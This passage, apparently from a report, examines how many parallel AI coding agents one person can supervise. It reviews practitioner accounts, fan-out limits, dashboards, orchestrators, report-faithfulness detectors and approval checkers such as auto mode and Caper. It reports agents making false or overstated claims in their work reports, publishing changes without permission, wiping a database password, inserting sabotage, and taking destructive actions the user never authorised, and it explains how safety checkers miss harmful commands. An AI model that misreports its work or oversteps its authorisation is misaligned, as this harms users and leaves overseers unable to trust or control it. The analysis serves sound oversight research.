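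Waymo gets this benefit because its assistants do not need to know a car's history. A question from a coding session often depends on what happened earlier, such as why the developer rejected the first approach. To answer the question about failed records in the import tool, a colleague would first have to find out what the records are for and whether missing ones would matter.

The saving disappears if colleagues need even a short time to catch up. In the pool of ten, requests already fill 80% of everyone's day. If reading the session's history added 90 seconds to each request, requests would fill the whole day and the queue would grow without limit.

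Reading the agent's summary would be quicker but riskier, because a colleague who did not write the brief is less likely to notice a false claim there. Second Thoughts quotes the Anthropic engineers as saying that their role was very often to tell the agent "no", because it broke basic constraints of the system or prepared for problems that might never arise. A reviewer must already know those constraints to do that.

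Researchers have proposed running robot fleets like call centres, with little coordination between operators. Whetten and colleagues came close to this in their explosives search, where either member of a pair could command any robot. If their orders conflicted, the robot followed the latest one. Many pairs divided the work themselves, with one person looking for mines and the other for bombs. Pairs that shared out the mine-sweeping robots more unequally found more mines (a correlation of 0.89), but there was no such link for bombs. Only about half of the 16 pairs had mines to find. Pairs also chose how to divide the work, so better pairs may have been more likely to specialise.

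The result still suggests that supervisors should divide agents by subject instead of pooling them. Each developer would then supervise sessions on the part of the program she knows, and would not need time to catch up. But her sessions would wait whenever she was busy or ill, even if a colleague had nothing to do. Some requests, such as one to delete a folder of temporary files, could still go to a shared queue, because the answer depends mostly on what the request contains.

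### Agents that get in each other's way

So far each agent has added a fixed amount of work, but agents that change the same program can also create work for each other. The developer ezyang (2026) ran three streams in parallel. One tried out a new feature on a realistic program, one fixed the problems the first had found, and one dealt with review comments and failed tests on those fixes. All three worked on a single stack of changes, in which each change builds on the ones below it, so a correction near the bottom can affect everything above. ezyang describes coordinating the streams as the main problem.

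The number of possible conflicts grows with the number of pairs of agents. Ten agents make 45 pairs and 40 make 780. Suppose any two agents have a 2% chance of conflicting on a given day, and each conflict takes the developer 15 minutes to sort out. With ten agents, she would spend about 14 minutes a day on conflicts, but with 40 she would spend almost four hours, about 17 times as long.

Agents can also delay each other when they work on different code. Smol AI's *High-Throughput Agents Need a Routed Monorepo* describes six parallel threads that could all put changes live, with tasks ranging from user logins to the release system. Their messages were soon mostly about which version was live, who controlled it, and whether another release was under way. The developers then stopped the threads working on features from releasing changes. Three tasks finished quickly, two produced changes that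 were ready to queue for release, and one thread, working on a release task, kept control. This is a single case from a company's own blog, but the fix takes little effort and no extra human attention.

Anthropic has handed much of the work of resolving merge conflicts to its agents. Teams usually avoid conflicts with a merge queue, which locks the repository while it merges each change, so that every change has to fit with the one before. At 30,000 merges a day, that would leave less than three seconds for each. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, a Japanese summary of the Anthropic engineers' post, explains that such a lock no longer works at this scale. The company merges thousands of changes in parallel, runs automatic tests after the merge and before release, and has Claude repair the conflicts. This spares its developers only the conflicts that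 tests can detect.

Even without conflicts, extra agents eventually run out of useful work. Olsen calls this task saturation, the point at which adding robots no longer improves performance. In one part of Whetten and colleagues' experiment, people only had to find bombs, and they had six robots for five buildings. A person alone found five bombs on average and a pair found about seven, so the second person added less than half as much as the first. The difference in bombs found per person between individuals and pairs was not statistically significant.

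Task diffusion is the researchers' term for work that becomes harder and less relevant as it goes on. For example, most of the mines lay near the entrances, where people had to clear them before the bomb robots could go in. The remaining mines were harder to find and mattered less.

A developer with 40 agents may run short of both important independent tasks and attention. If her project has five such tasks, a sixth agent has to either split one of them, which invites conflicts, or take on something less important. Either way, it will need her attention as often as the others do. This may partly explain why Demirer and colleagues found a much larger increase in code than in releases.

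### Spare agents as a safeguard

One clear advantage of cheap agents over vehicles is that a developer can give the same task to three sessions, whereas no company sends three robotaxis for one passenger. If each attempt independently has a 70% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 97% of the time.

She still has to work out which attempt succeeded. If good tests can identify it, she reviews only that result. Otherwise she may have to read all three. Using the times from the earlier example, that takes 95 minutes including the brief, compared with 47 minutes for one attempt and its occasional rework.

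Extra agents can also check each other's work. Suppose each checking agent misses 20% of faults. If three checkers make their mistakes independently, few faults get past all of them. The last column shows the result if half of each checker's misses are faults that every checker misses.

| Checkers | Faults missed by all, independent errors | Faults missed by all, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
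| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |

When checkers share errors, the second checker provides almost all the benefit, and adding more never brings the proportion of missed faults below 10%.

When the same model does the work and checks it, the worker and the checker are likely to make the same errors. Lee warns of blind spots in that arrangement, but adds that using a different model does not guarantee a better result. Two different models can also make the same error if they start from the same mistake. If the developer who wanted numbered pages had given three agents the same vague brief, all three might have built the wrong page, and three checkers with that brief might all have approved it.

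A confident closing message may also sway a checker that reads the first agent's report, as it did the judges in Advani's study. It is safer to give the checker only the original requirement and the finished work. A compiler or a test written before the work began is even more independent, although the Bun port's tests and two AI reviewers all missed the same leftover number.

Adding checkers can also give a person more to read. If an automatic reviewer produces ten findings and only three lead to corrections, as in another of Lee's illustrations, someone still has to consider the other seven. If two reviewers report the same fault in different words, that person has to consider it twice.

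A team can plant known faults to test whether its checkers make the same errors. Suppose it plants 100, and two checkers miss 20 each. If their errors were independent, both would miss about four of the same faults. If both miss the same 11, a third checker of the same kind would probably catch only one more.

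## What have people who run many coding agents at once found?

Developers who steer each coding agent themselves mostly report managing three to six at a time. Those who report running dozens or thousands usually hand out small, separate tasks, let other agents do the steering, or no longer read the code.

### Fourteen developers at Microsoft

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, all of whom worked at Microsoft's research organisation. Eight of them usually had three sessions open. The most sessions they had each run at once ranged from three to eight, and one person also sent small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. Even these heavy users estimated that they spent 49% of their coding time with a single session, 45% with several, and 6% without AI.

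All 14 found coordinating and watching the sessions a burden. They stepped in when a session finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but people missed them most consistently. One developer would come back to a session and find it stuck. Ten people arranged their screens to see every session at a glance but still missed updates when they turned away even briefly. Unnoticed problems also caused most of the delay in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, although a stalled coding session wastes only working time.

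People also lost track of what each session was for. One person could not remember or find the instructions from an earlier window. Seven people kept text files of decisions and results, and one of the seven read many such files and no longer looked at code. Files written by agents may contain the same kinds of false claims as any other work report.

The developers had a good reason not to read everything. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that one request to its coding agent produces about 3,200 words of output. At their average reading speed of 238 words a minute, reading that output takes 13 minutes, or 40 minutes for one request in each of three sessions.

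Eleven people divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One had let sessions overlap and spent longer reconciling the differences than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another.

The typical figure of three may be too high, because the researchers invited only people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions at once. That left out anyone who had tried it and gone back to one. Also, half of the participants were doctoral students on internships, who may not have to maintain the code long term.

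### The tasks Willison ran on the side

In October 2025, the independent developer Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, explained why he had changed his mind about running several agents. He had doubted the benefit because he struggled to review the output of even one. He could still review only one significant change at a time, but some other tasks added little to that work:

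- Research, such as finding out whether two software libraries work together. He reads the answer and usually does not keep the code.
- Small maintenance jobs, such as fixing a warning that appears when the tests run. Little is at stake if the agent gets one wrong.
- Work he had specified in detail. He has already chosen the approach, so he only has to check that the agent followed it.

All three reduce the time he needs for review, so he could add agents without falling further behind. He also saved time by switching off approval prompts where he was confident that malicious instructions could not reach the agent. He wrote that he still needed to make a habit of isolating the agents on his own computer to limit the damage they could do.

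Five weeks later, Willison (2025) had six agents running in six windows and called it "parallel agent delirium". By the following spring, he told an interviewer that running four agents in parallel wore him out by 11 in the morning.

Slashdot's *Creator of Claude Code Reveals His Workflow* quotes a January 2026 account by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code and leads its development. He ran five sessions in numbered terminal tabs and another five to ten in a web browser, with notifications when one needed an answer. He advised giving the agent a way to verify its own work, which he said makes the result two to three times better. Alpha Insights, a blog that quotes this advice, describes a simpler arrangement, with one window for each of three to five projects.

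### Judgement happens one decision at a time

Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, puts his own ceiling at three to four threads in a typical session. The agents can write code simultaneously, but he has to evaluate it and make the decisions one at a time. Extra agents worked in the background but did not free his attention as he had expected, because they kept raising urgent questions, such as whether to stop a thread that was drifting from the program's design. Between decisions, he worried about the threads he had not checked for a while.

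Osmani now decides how long he will work before he starts any agents. For a two-hour session with three agents, he gives each a task that it can finish in that time and that he can review in 30 minutes. If he does the reviews within the two hours, they take 90 minutes, and reviewing a fourth agent's work would fill the remaining 30. Review time alone therefore nearly explains his limit on the number of agents.

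He found that he got more code he was willing to merge from three well-reviewed threads than from six half-supervised ones. The size and difficulty of each task mattered more than the number of agents. He finds two agents working on unfamiliar design problems more tiring than four doing well-defined migrations, such as moving a program to a new version of a library. He warns that people who go past their limit start accepting work without reviewing it carefully, and that this feels productive.

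Julien Danjou runs between five and twenty agents on a busy day, and few of them write code. Danjou, in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, describes agents that draft marketing copy, prepare sales follow-ups, work on a personnel policy and analyse data for the company he heads. When he has too many, four things go wrong together:

- He forgets what an agent was doing.
- He approves work, such as a sales email, that he has not really read.
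- He thinks less carefully about the decisions that need it most.
- He is exhausted by the constant switching.

On a good day he keeps to about six. On a bad day he has fifteen and is overwhelmed by noon.

Danjou applies the fan-out ratio to himself. Most of his agents finish within a couple of minutes, so by the neglect-time formula he has 24 seconds for each decision if he keeps six busy (120 ÷ 24 + 1 = 6) and about six seconds if he keeps twenty busy. Twenty is too many, because nobody can judge a sales email properly in six seconds. Faster agents would leave him even less time.

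He also cites research on interruptions in which people took more than 20 minutes to return fully to a task. That delay cannot apply to every switch between agents, or nobody could manage six that report back every few minutes, but it may apply to demanding work. When Danjou has to think hard, he sometimes runs a single agent, and at other times he lets several finish and reviews their work together. Long mechanical jobs need almost none of his attention, because he can start one and leave it for hours.

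### Handing the steering to an agent

*An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) reports a similar limit at OpenAI, where most engineers could comfortably manage three to five sessions. With more, their productivity fell. They forgot which session was doing what, switched between windows to put agents back on track, and had to work out why long tasks had stalled. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) compares three sessions that ask frequent questions to three colleagues who interrupt at the same time.

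The OpenAI team built Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task on its task board. Symphony restarts any agent that crashes or stalls, so nobody has to notice the failure. Agents do not start a task until others have finished the work it depends on. Engineers describe what they want and review the results, but no longer watch the sessions. When a product manager or designer requests a feature, the agent returns a review package that includes a video of the feature working.

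Some teams merged six times as many pull requests within the first three weeks. But the engineers could no longer correct an agent partway through, and some results missed the point completely. They responded by improving the tests, instructions and documentation instead of fixing the code by hand. They still work directly with a session on ambiguous problems, and Symphony lets them concentrate on one of these at a time.

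Kotliarskyi and colleagues say they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, because they can throw it away. That is true of the agent's work, but somebody has to look at an attempt to know that it failed. They also do not say how many agents each engineer oversees, how long reviews take or how many faults get through. The sixfold increase therefore shows that teams merged more, but not how well anyone checked the work.

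Oskar Groth, the only employee of a company that makes Mac apps, built something similar for himself. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes how he used to run several threads by hand, copying bug reports from one to another and trying to remember which agent was changing which code. In late August 2026 he began using an orchestrator for each project. It creates a thread for each piece of work and brings him the questions, but builds nothing itself.

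Groth now uses several layers of agents. One agent coordinates the whole company and sends him a digest each morning. Below it, each product or area, such as customer support, has its own orchestrator, which assigns each outcome, such as fixing a bug, to an agent with its own branch. A fresh agent reviews the change before it is merged. Groth makes the decisions about taste, direction and money himself.

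When he used the same basic arrangement in OpenAI's Codex, he still often had to go into individual threads. He moved to Claude Code when Anthropic released its Opus 5.5 model, and credits the model for the improvement. His app Backdrop received 363 commits between January and early September, then 2,028 in two weeks from the end of September. Some of that growth may only reflect more frequent commits, since he used to work for a day or more before saving one.

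Another of his apps, Sensei, merged 662 pull requests in five days, or about 132 a day. At 30 minutes each, one day's reviews would take a person 66 hours. Even at one minute each, they would take more than two hours, so Groth must be relying on the agents for most of the checking. He says he is now the bottleneck.

Cherny reported the largest numbers. In June 2026 he told a conference that he had been managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning, and that on some days he managed thousands or tens of thousands (Goldman 2026, in Fortune). Tens of thousands would be a large part of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform in August, so he may have been counting every agent that ran during a day.

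Cherny also said that another Claude now prompts most of these agents instead of the person. His figure therefore describes how much work can result from one person's instructions, and it is not comparable with Osmani's three or four threads, each of which Osmani briefs and reviews himself.

### Twenty agents and unread code

Steve Yegge, a longtime programming blogger, is the best-known person who chose not to read. He had already given an agent access to his live cloud systems, where it wiped a database password and locked his network, according to his account, which Willison quoted in July 2025.

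In *Welcome to Gas Town*, Yegge (2026) introduced an orchestrator that he said let one person use 20 to 30 agents productively. He had never looked at its code, nor had he read the 225,000 lines of his earlier tool Beads, which had tens of thousands of users. He designed features and wrote tasks, and the agents did the rest.

Much of Gas Town exists to supervise its other parts. The person mostly talks to an agent called the Mayor. One agent watches the workers and helps those that are stuck, and another merges their changes one at a time. Agents often waited for input instead of starting work, so the software prompts them shortly after launch. One agent's only job is to check on another every five minutes.

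Yegge reported that agents sometimes fixed the same bug two or three times, and somebody had to choose between the versions. Other fixes disappeared, and some lost designs had to be redone. He accepted this waste because the total output was so high. Running the agents was also expensive, and he expected to need a third paid account within about a week. Appleton, in *Gas Town's Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale*, puts the cost at thousands of dollars a month and argues that design and critical thinking become the bottleneck at this scale.

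By May, Yegge had moved all his work from Gas Town to a successor system, as he notes in *Welcome to Gas City* (2026). In August, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that he had only ever used Gas Town to build itself. It had stopped working with Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which kept making small changes to Gas Town instead of doing real work. That weakens the claim of productive use in January, because much of the output went into Gas Town itself. It also shows that a new model can break an arrangement that worked with the previous one, just as a different new model improved Groth's.

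A developer who writes the blog Tech Trenches closely supervised an agent during a session in which it produced 17 pull requests in two repositories. The agent's work needed 32 corrections after it was written. The agent published changes without permission twice, used the wrong icons and colours, and wrote code that let any user post in any other user's chat. Another instance of the same model found that security hole. No fault from the session reached the live product.

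The agents that reviewed the work did not catch every mistake. The software hid the copy button from people who had not logged in, and both reviewers approved this. The developer saw no reason to forbid copying text, since it changes nothing on the server. The same model had twice defended the mistake, but an agent wrote the two-line fix at once when asked.

### How tiring is it?

Fatigue appears in nearly all these accounts, and two surveys looked at it more broadly. For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 workers at large US companies for the Boston Consulting Group. They asked whether people had ever felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, and 14% of those who used AI said yes. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) gives the wording of the question.

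The Decoder reports that overseeing agents was the strongest source of strain in one study. According to Big Medium, participants whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort than those whose tools needed little, and reported 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload.

People who used two AI tools reported being more productive than those who used one, and those who used three reported a smaller further gain. Fortune (2026) reports that self-rated productivity fell sharply among people who used four or more.

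This resembles the three to five sessions that OpenAI's engineers could manage, but the match may be a coincidence because the survey counted tools rather than agents. Someone can use a chatbot, a translator and a program that takes meeting notes without overseeing any agents, while a single coding tool can run twenty. The survey also compared different people at one moment, and those with the heaviest workloads may use more tools, so it does not show that adding a fourth tool makes anyone less productive.

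For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said that agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervision mentally demanding. Supervising may take less time than writing code but require more concentration.

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did this more often, and so did those who knew of security or privacy problems. The people who use agents most may also hear most about what goes wrong, so the survey does not show that knowing about such problems makes developers careless.

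The amount of freedom the agents had depended far more on the developer than on the activity. Two people doing the same work might therefore need very different amounts of time per agent, so the number of agents that suits one may not suit the other.

The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media, personal referrals and a paid survey site. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had answered too quickly, so the figures describe a filtered group rather than developers in general.

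### What made the high numbers possible

The accounts with the most agents differ in whether the tasks were separate, whether the results were easy to check, and whether anyone read them. The table includes Sumner's port of Bun, which was checked mostly against the old program and its tests.

| Account | Agents at once | Separate tasks? | Easy to check? | Did the person read the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
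| Developer with cloud sessions, interviewed by Long and colleagues | 20 | Yes, isolated issues | Probably, because the issues were small | Not stated |
| Bun port | About 64 | Mostly, file by file | Yes | Much of the code |
| Danjou | 5 to 20 | Yes, for different departments | Often not, because the work needs judgement | Not always |
| Yegge | 20 to 30 | Partly, with some duplicated work | No | None of the code |
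| Groth | Not stated | Yes, with a branch for each outcome | Partly, through reviewing agents | At most a small part |
| Cherny | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Not stated | Partly, through agents that review security | Not stated |

In most rows, including Danjou's, the agents worked on separate tasks, but he was still overwhelmed with fifteen. Every finished task still needs a decision, and if each decision takes careful thought, one person can supervise only a few agents.

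The Bun port is the only account in which one person ran dozens of agents, read much of the result and had strong outside evidence that it was correct. Groth replaced much of his own checking with other agents, and Yegge accepted that some of the work would be wrong or lost. An employer therefore cannot use their numbers to judge how many agents a person can oversee while still being responsible for the result.

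The number of agents one person steers at once has not clearly risen over the year, although the models improved greatly. Willison ran six in November 2025, OpenAI's engineers each managed three to five by April 2026, and Danjou keeps to about six. These figures do not establish a trend, because they come from different people doing different work. But if the agents' ability had been the main limit, better models should have raised the numbers by now.

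### Who writes these accounts

Most of the writers have a reason to be positive about running many agents. Cherny leads development of the product he describes, and OpenAI sells the agents that Symphony runs. Long and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells a coding assistant. Yegge was introducing his own orchestrator. Developers who tried several agents and went back to one have less reason to write about it, and an account of thirty agents attracts more readers than an account of two.

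The low limits are more believable because Osmani and Danjou both favour using agents and still report that they cannot manage many well. OpenAI's figure of three to five is slightly weaker evidence, because it appears in an article that presents a way around that limit. The accounts are also not fully independent. Writers in this small group read each other's work, and Osmani's article starts from Willison's remark about being worn out by 11 a.m.

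People are also poor judges of their own speed with AI. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer on their tasks. Those developers used earlier tools, so the figure may not hold today. However, nobody in the accounts above checked their impressions by comparing their speed with and without AI.

None of these writers counted the faults they missed. The limits they report show when the work began to feel unmanageable, and their checking may have worsened before then.

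## Which supervision tools have been tested on agents, and what did they change?

Researchers and companies have tested several tools from fleet control rooms on AI agents. The tools mostly made it easier to keep more agents busy. There is much less evidence that they help a person catch an agent's mistakes.

A tool can shorten interaction time in the fan-out formula, for example by showing a supervisor which session needs her. It can also lengthen activity time by letting each agent work longer without her. But a tool may only hide work by handing part of the supervision to software whose mistakes nobody counts. She then supervises more agents without anyone knowing how well she supervises them.

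### A status board for parallel sessions

After their interviews, Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, which runs beside a developer's usual coding software. It has three parts:

- A planner points out which tasks would change the same file or depend on each other, and suggests how to divide them among agents.
- A logger records each session and writes short summaries of it.
- A dashboard shows a card for each task, which turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs attention and green when the agent reports that it has finished.

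In August 2026, each of 16 developers worked on two small apps for up to 20 minutes apiece, one with the tool and the other with only GitHub Copilot. Each app came with six tickets (written requests for a change). The researchers varied the order and which app went with which tool, so neither practice nor an easier app should explain the results.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
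| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first five differences were statistically significant, and the last two were not. Throughput rose by 63%, and 14 of the 16 developers preferred the tool to their current setup.

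The dashboard probably helped by reducing the time people lost by not noticing that an agent needed them. It also shortened interactions, because people found it easier to switch between sessions. It did not help agents work longer alone.

The tool increased span by about one agent. Participants using it ran about three agents at their peak, which is what the experienced developers in the interviews typically ran without it. Fifteen of the 16 participants rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at parallel coding, so the trial doesn't show whether the tool would help an expert run four or five.

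The participants also did not have to review or merge any code. They finished a ticket every 2.2 minutes on average with the tool and every 3.7 minutes without it. If each ticket then took ten minutes to review, the times would be 12.2 and 13.7 minutes, and the gain would shrink from 63% to about 12%.

### Why people did not feel more in control

The tool did not significantly improve people's sense of control, but it may still have changed it. With only 16 participants, the published p-value is consistent with anything from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about 1.3 points. The improvement in noticing when an agent needed them was 2.6 points, well outside that range, so the tool helped people much more with noticing than with feeling in control.

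The interviews suggest why. A yellow card shows that an agent has stopped, but the developer still has to work out what went wrong. A card also doesn't show whether a working agent is taking the wrong approach. One participant described a tendency to keep going and ask fewer follow-up questions. Asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the setup without it.

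Some of the effort the tool removed had been useful. Two participants said that checking on sessions by hand had helped them remember what each agent was doing, and another described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. This resembles Bainbridge's irony of automation, because the tool took over the routine tracking that had kept people familiar with the code.

Even a clear rise in perceived control would have shown only how people felt. The trial didn't measure whether they found more faults.

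### Software that checks the reports

Yang and colleagues, who found false or unsupported claims in 37% of work reports, also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra language model to detect them. FaithDetector compares each claim in a report with the log of the preceding work, labels it faithful or unfaithful, and gives its evidence. Its instructions cover the kinds of false claim that the researchers had already found, such as overstated success. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and logs and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

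On 419 reports, FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 score of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple request. This score combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that get flagged. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

which is low if either measure is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector scored 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones. The first figure matters more to a supervisor, and the average makes the detector look better than that.

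The researchers scored 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. Their percentages imply the following counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

For the developer who receives 40 reports a day, FaithDetector would raise about 45 flags, four of them wrong, and miss about six unfaithful claims. If she spent a minute on each flag, her interaction time would fall from the 6 hours and 40 minutes it took to check every report to 45 minutes.

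But if a large fleet of agents produced 1,000 such reports a day, the detector would miss about 154 unfaithful claims and raise about 1,130 flags. Reading the flags at a minute each would take one person about 19 hours. The score counts trivial and serious claims equally, so it doesn't measure how many of the missed ones would matter.

The flags would become less reliable if the agents improved, as alarms do when faults are rare. If only one claim in a hundred were unfaithful, about 72% of the flags would be wrong.

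Yang and colleagues warn that the human labels may share errors with the detector. They tested the detector only on past reports, so we don't know how supervisors would respond to its flags. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% accepted malicious code.

Another option is to send the flags back to the agent before it delivers its report. The agent might then correct itself and work longer before needing a person, but Yang and colleagues have not tested this.

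### Orders through an orchestrator

One instruction can start many drones or agents, as when a swarm commander orders a survey of a building without choosing the drones, or a developer gives an orchestrator a goal without briefing each agent. But the person then sees less of each one and has less influence over it, as Perkins found with robots and OpenAI's engineers found with Symphony.

A developer who uses an orchestrator may also know less about what her order will set off than the operator of a robot swarm, where designers have fixed the robots' behaviours in advance. An orchestrator writes new instructions each time, and if it gets the goal wrong, every agent below it may start from the same mistake.

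Yang and colleagues point out that agents return condensed summaries to the orchestrator without a human reading them first. If 37% of reports contain a false claim, the chance that at least one of ten independent reports feeding into a summary contains one is about 99%. Nobody has measured how often such claims reach the human supervisor.

Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that an orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message in a lower agent's session, so the task looks as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic's automatic checker therefore examines each task when the orchestrator hands it out, and can block it. The checker also examines the lower agent's actions when the results come back, but then it only adds a warning.

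Better coordination seems to help the agents themselves. Long and colleagues cite a study in which tools that were better at finding dependencies between tasks improved the pass rate by 14%, made the work 2.1 times as fast and cut costs by 35%. These figures do not measure how well anyone supervised the work.

An orchestrator shortens the person's interaction time because she deals with one agent instead of twenty. But much of the work continues out of her sight, since the orchestrator still has to brief the workers, answer their questions and judge their results.

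### AI code reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a pull request and comments on faults before a person does, or instead of one. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviews spread while human reviews became less common. AI review saves developers review time, partly because they review less.

It is unclear how much the AI reviewers miss. He et al. measured how widely they were used, not what they overlooked. Sumner reported the faults that got through in the Bun port but not how many the AI reviewers caught, so his account gives no miss rate either. Until teams run tests such as planting known faults, they can't tell how much of the saved time comes from skipped checking.

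### Letting software approve commands

There is more evidence on software that approves an agent's commands. One example is Claude Code's auto mode, which is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. It allows edits inside the project folder and harmless actions such as reading files. Most other actions go to a checking model, which first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then looks more carefully at any action it flagged.

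Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be between about 9% and 30%.

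In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not clearly authorise an agent to overwrite a branch's history.

Auto mode mainly increases activity time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. In theory, the supervisor in the earlier example, who could keep four agents working while reading every prompt, could then keep 36 working.

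Actual spans are much lower. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the robotics company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding and mostly runs three or four sessions, about as many as OpenAI's engineers managed by hand. Anthropic reports in its announcement of the new default that business users of auto mode deliver about 25% more pull requests. The gain is far less than ninefold, probably because other work, such as review, limits how much they can finish.

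The users Vorwerck interviewed still take back control when an action would be hard to undo. Zhou checks Claude's reviews of other people's code before they go out. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto approves each step himself when he works on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

### How much harm gets through

Anthropic looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But the comparison is probably unfair to manual approval, because people such as the Gusto engineer switch to it for their riskiest work.

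An outside test found a much higher miss rate. Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code deliberately vague instructions for tasks such as deleting old branches or cancelling jobs. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of the test, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions it should have blocked. Some of these never reached the checking model, but that model also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did examine.

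*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on commands that looked harmless but ran a tool that deleted or overwrote files. In one example, the user asked for a database update with the command "make migrate", and auto mode allowed the command, which also dropped three tables. Of 102 such tasks, 62.7% ended in harm. Both the agent and the checker ran on other companies' models, so this is a test of auto mode's design more than of the product customers get.

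They then replaced the checker with their own system, Caper. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records the effects and shows them to a checking model. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result, and otherwise it restores the earlier state. In the database example, the file shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper blocked the command. The share of tasks with harm fell to 6.9%. In Caper's main version, an approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, and computing cost about two cents per task.

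In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) wrote out the rules with examples of what each one does and does not forbid. One model then caught 98.2% of the forbidden actions, up from 89.3%, and needlessly interrupted 4.8% of harmless ones, down from 30.6%. Checking a thousand actions cost 46 cents. But Beno works for a company that makes approval tools, and the actions were synthetic.

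| Test | Harm that got through | Harmless actions or tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real cases at Anthropic | 17% of actions | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, vague instructions | 81% of actions | 19.8% |
| Auto mode's design, harm hidden in a tool | 62.7% of tasks | 3.9% |
| Caper in Claude Code, harm hidden in a tool | 6.9% of tasks | 2.0% |
| Beno's best-documented model, written rules | 1.8% of actions | 4.8% |

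These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. But they show that a miss rate depends heavily on the test, so a company can't assume that a vendor's figure applies to its own work.

Caper can undo changes only inside the isolated copy, so Wu, Chen and colleagues ran it with the network switched off. It can report that a command tried to contact a cloud provider, but not what the provider would have done in response, such as deleting a customer's database. Caper therefore works best on copies, where a supervisor already has time to step in.

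### Does the checker share the worker's blind spots?

With any of these tools, the checking model may repeat the worker's errors. This objection is stronger for auto mode, because Anthropic uses its own model to check its own agents.

A checker might do better than the worker if it has different evidence. Anthropic's checker sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands, which keeps the agent from talking the checker into a bad decision. The checker did worse when Anthropic included the explanations and results.

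The test by Wu, Chen and colleagues supports this reply. With five systems that judged only the text of requests and commands, 14.8% to 18.8% of one set of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any approval. Some of these systems used models from different companies, but none had information about what a command would do. When the researchers gave their own checking model the observed effects, harm in the hidden-tool tasks fell from 17.6% to 7.8%, and the model blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions instead of 61.8%. FaithDetector also did much better than the simple request, using the same model and records, because its instructions told it what to look for.

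With a less capable checker, however, the observed effects reduced unnecessary blocking but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so better evidence didn't make up for a weak model.

Human checkers may also find it harder to recognise the dangerous commands that software misses. In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the software blocked, but only about 5% of those that it let through.

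Mistakes about what the user wanted are the hardest for any checker to find, because the log and the command's effects may both look fine. The user can prevent some of these mistakes by writing down beforehand what an agent may do, as in Beno's rules. She spends time writing the rules and updating them whenever the work changes, but not on every command.

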